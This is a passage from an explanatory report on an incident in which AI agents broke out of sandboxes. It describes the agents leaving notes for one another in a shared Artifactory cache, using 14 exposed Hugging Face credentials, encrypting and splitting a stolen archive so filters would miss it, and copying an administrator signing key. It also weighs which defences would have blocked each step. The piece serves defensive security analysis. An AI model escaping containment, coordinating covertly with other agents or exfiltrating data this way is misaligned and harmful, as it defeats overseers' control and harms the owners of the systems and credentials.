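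Green's larger worry is that isolated agents can still affect one another through whatever they share. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared cache, and those instructions changed what other agents did. He writes that replacing the cache with email or shared documents would supply "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. OpenAI researchers have shown that planted instructions can copy themselves between models in this way, though Green says nobody has seen it happen outside tests.

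Other evidence also suggests that standard security products aren't enough. In a test by Trail of Bits, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of ordinary virtual machines often enough to remove "all doubt" about its ability (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Researchers told Sabin that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents (2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). One of METR's investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

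Horatau seems right about how the agents first got out. Sharing a login and a writable cache was an ordinary mistake, and so was ignoring the June alert. But his explanation doesn't account for how quickly the agents found a new route after the repair. Companies have always made such mistakes and often had time to correct them before anyone noticed. A large group of capable agents leaves much less time. Companies are also giving agents more access, which raises the stakes. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have refused to do a year earlier.

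The reference design would have removed the exit the agents used. Each compartment could have its own read-only copy of approved packages, delivered over a one-way link, so agents would have nowhere to leave notes and no internet-connected service to take over. Researchers would have to wait for someone to approve and deliver new packages, the kind of delay Artifactory was meant to avoid.

### What encryption would not have touched

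The agents could still have used Artifactory as a message board if OpenAI had encrypted its disks and run it in an enclave, because they had permission to write there. The enclave would have hidden their notes from anyone inspecting the server's memory.

It also wouldn't have stopped the agents from using other people's credentials. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset. A valid credential sent over an encrypted connection passes the server's cryptographic checks.

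The agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive taken from Hugging Face, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. A filter for private data would have found only random-looking data. An upload cap designed to protect model weights wouldn't have blocked 16 MB either.

Stricter key control could have limited the later damage. On 13 July, agents copied the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials, and six days later agents running a different model recovered it. If a key management service had held that key and only produced signatures on request, agents in control of Artifactory could still have requested signatures, but they couldn't have left the key for others to find.
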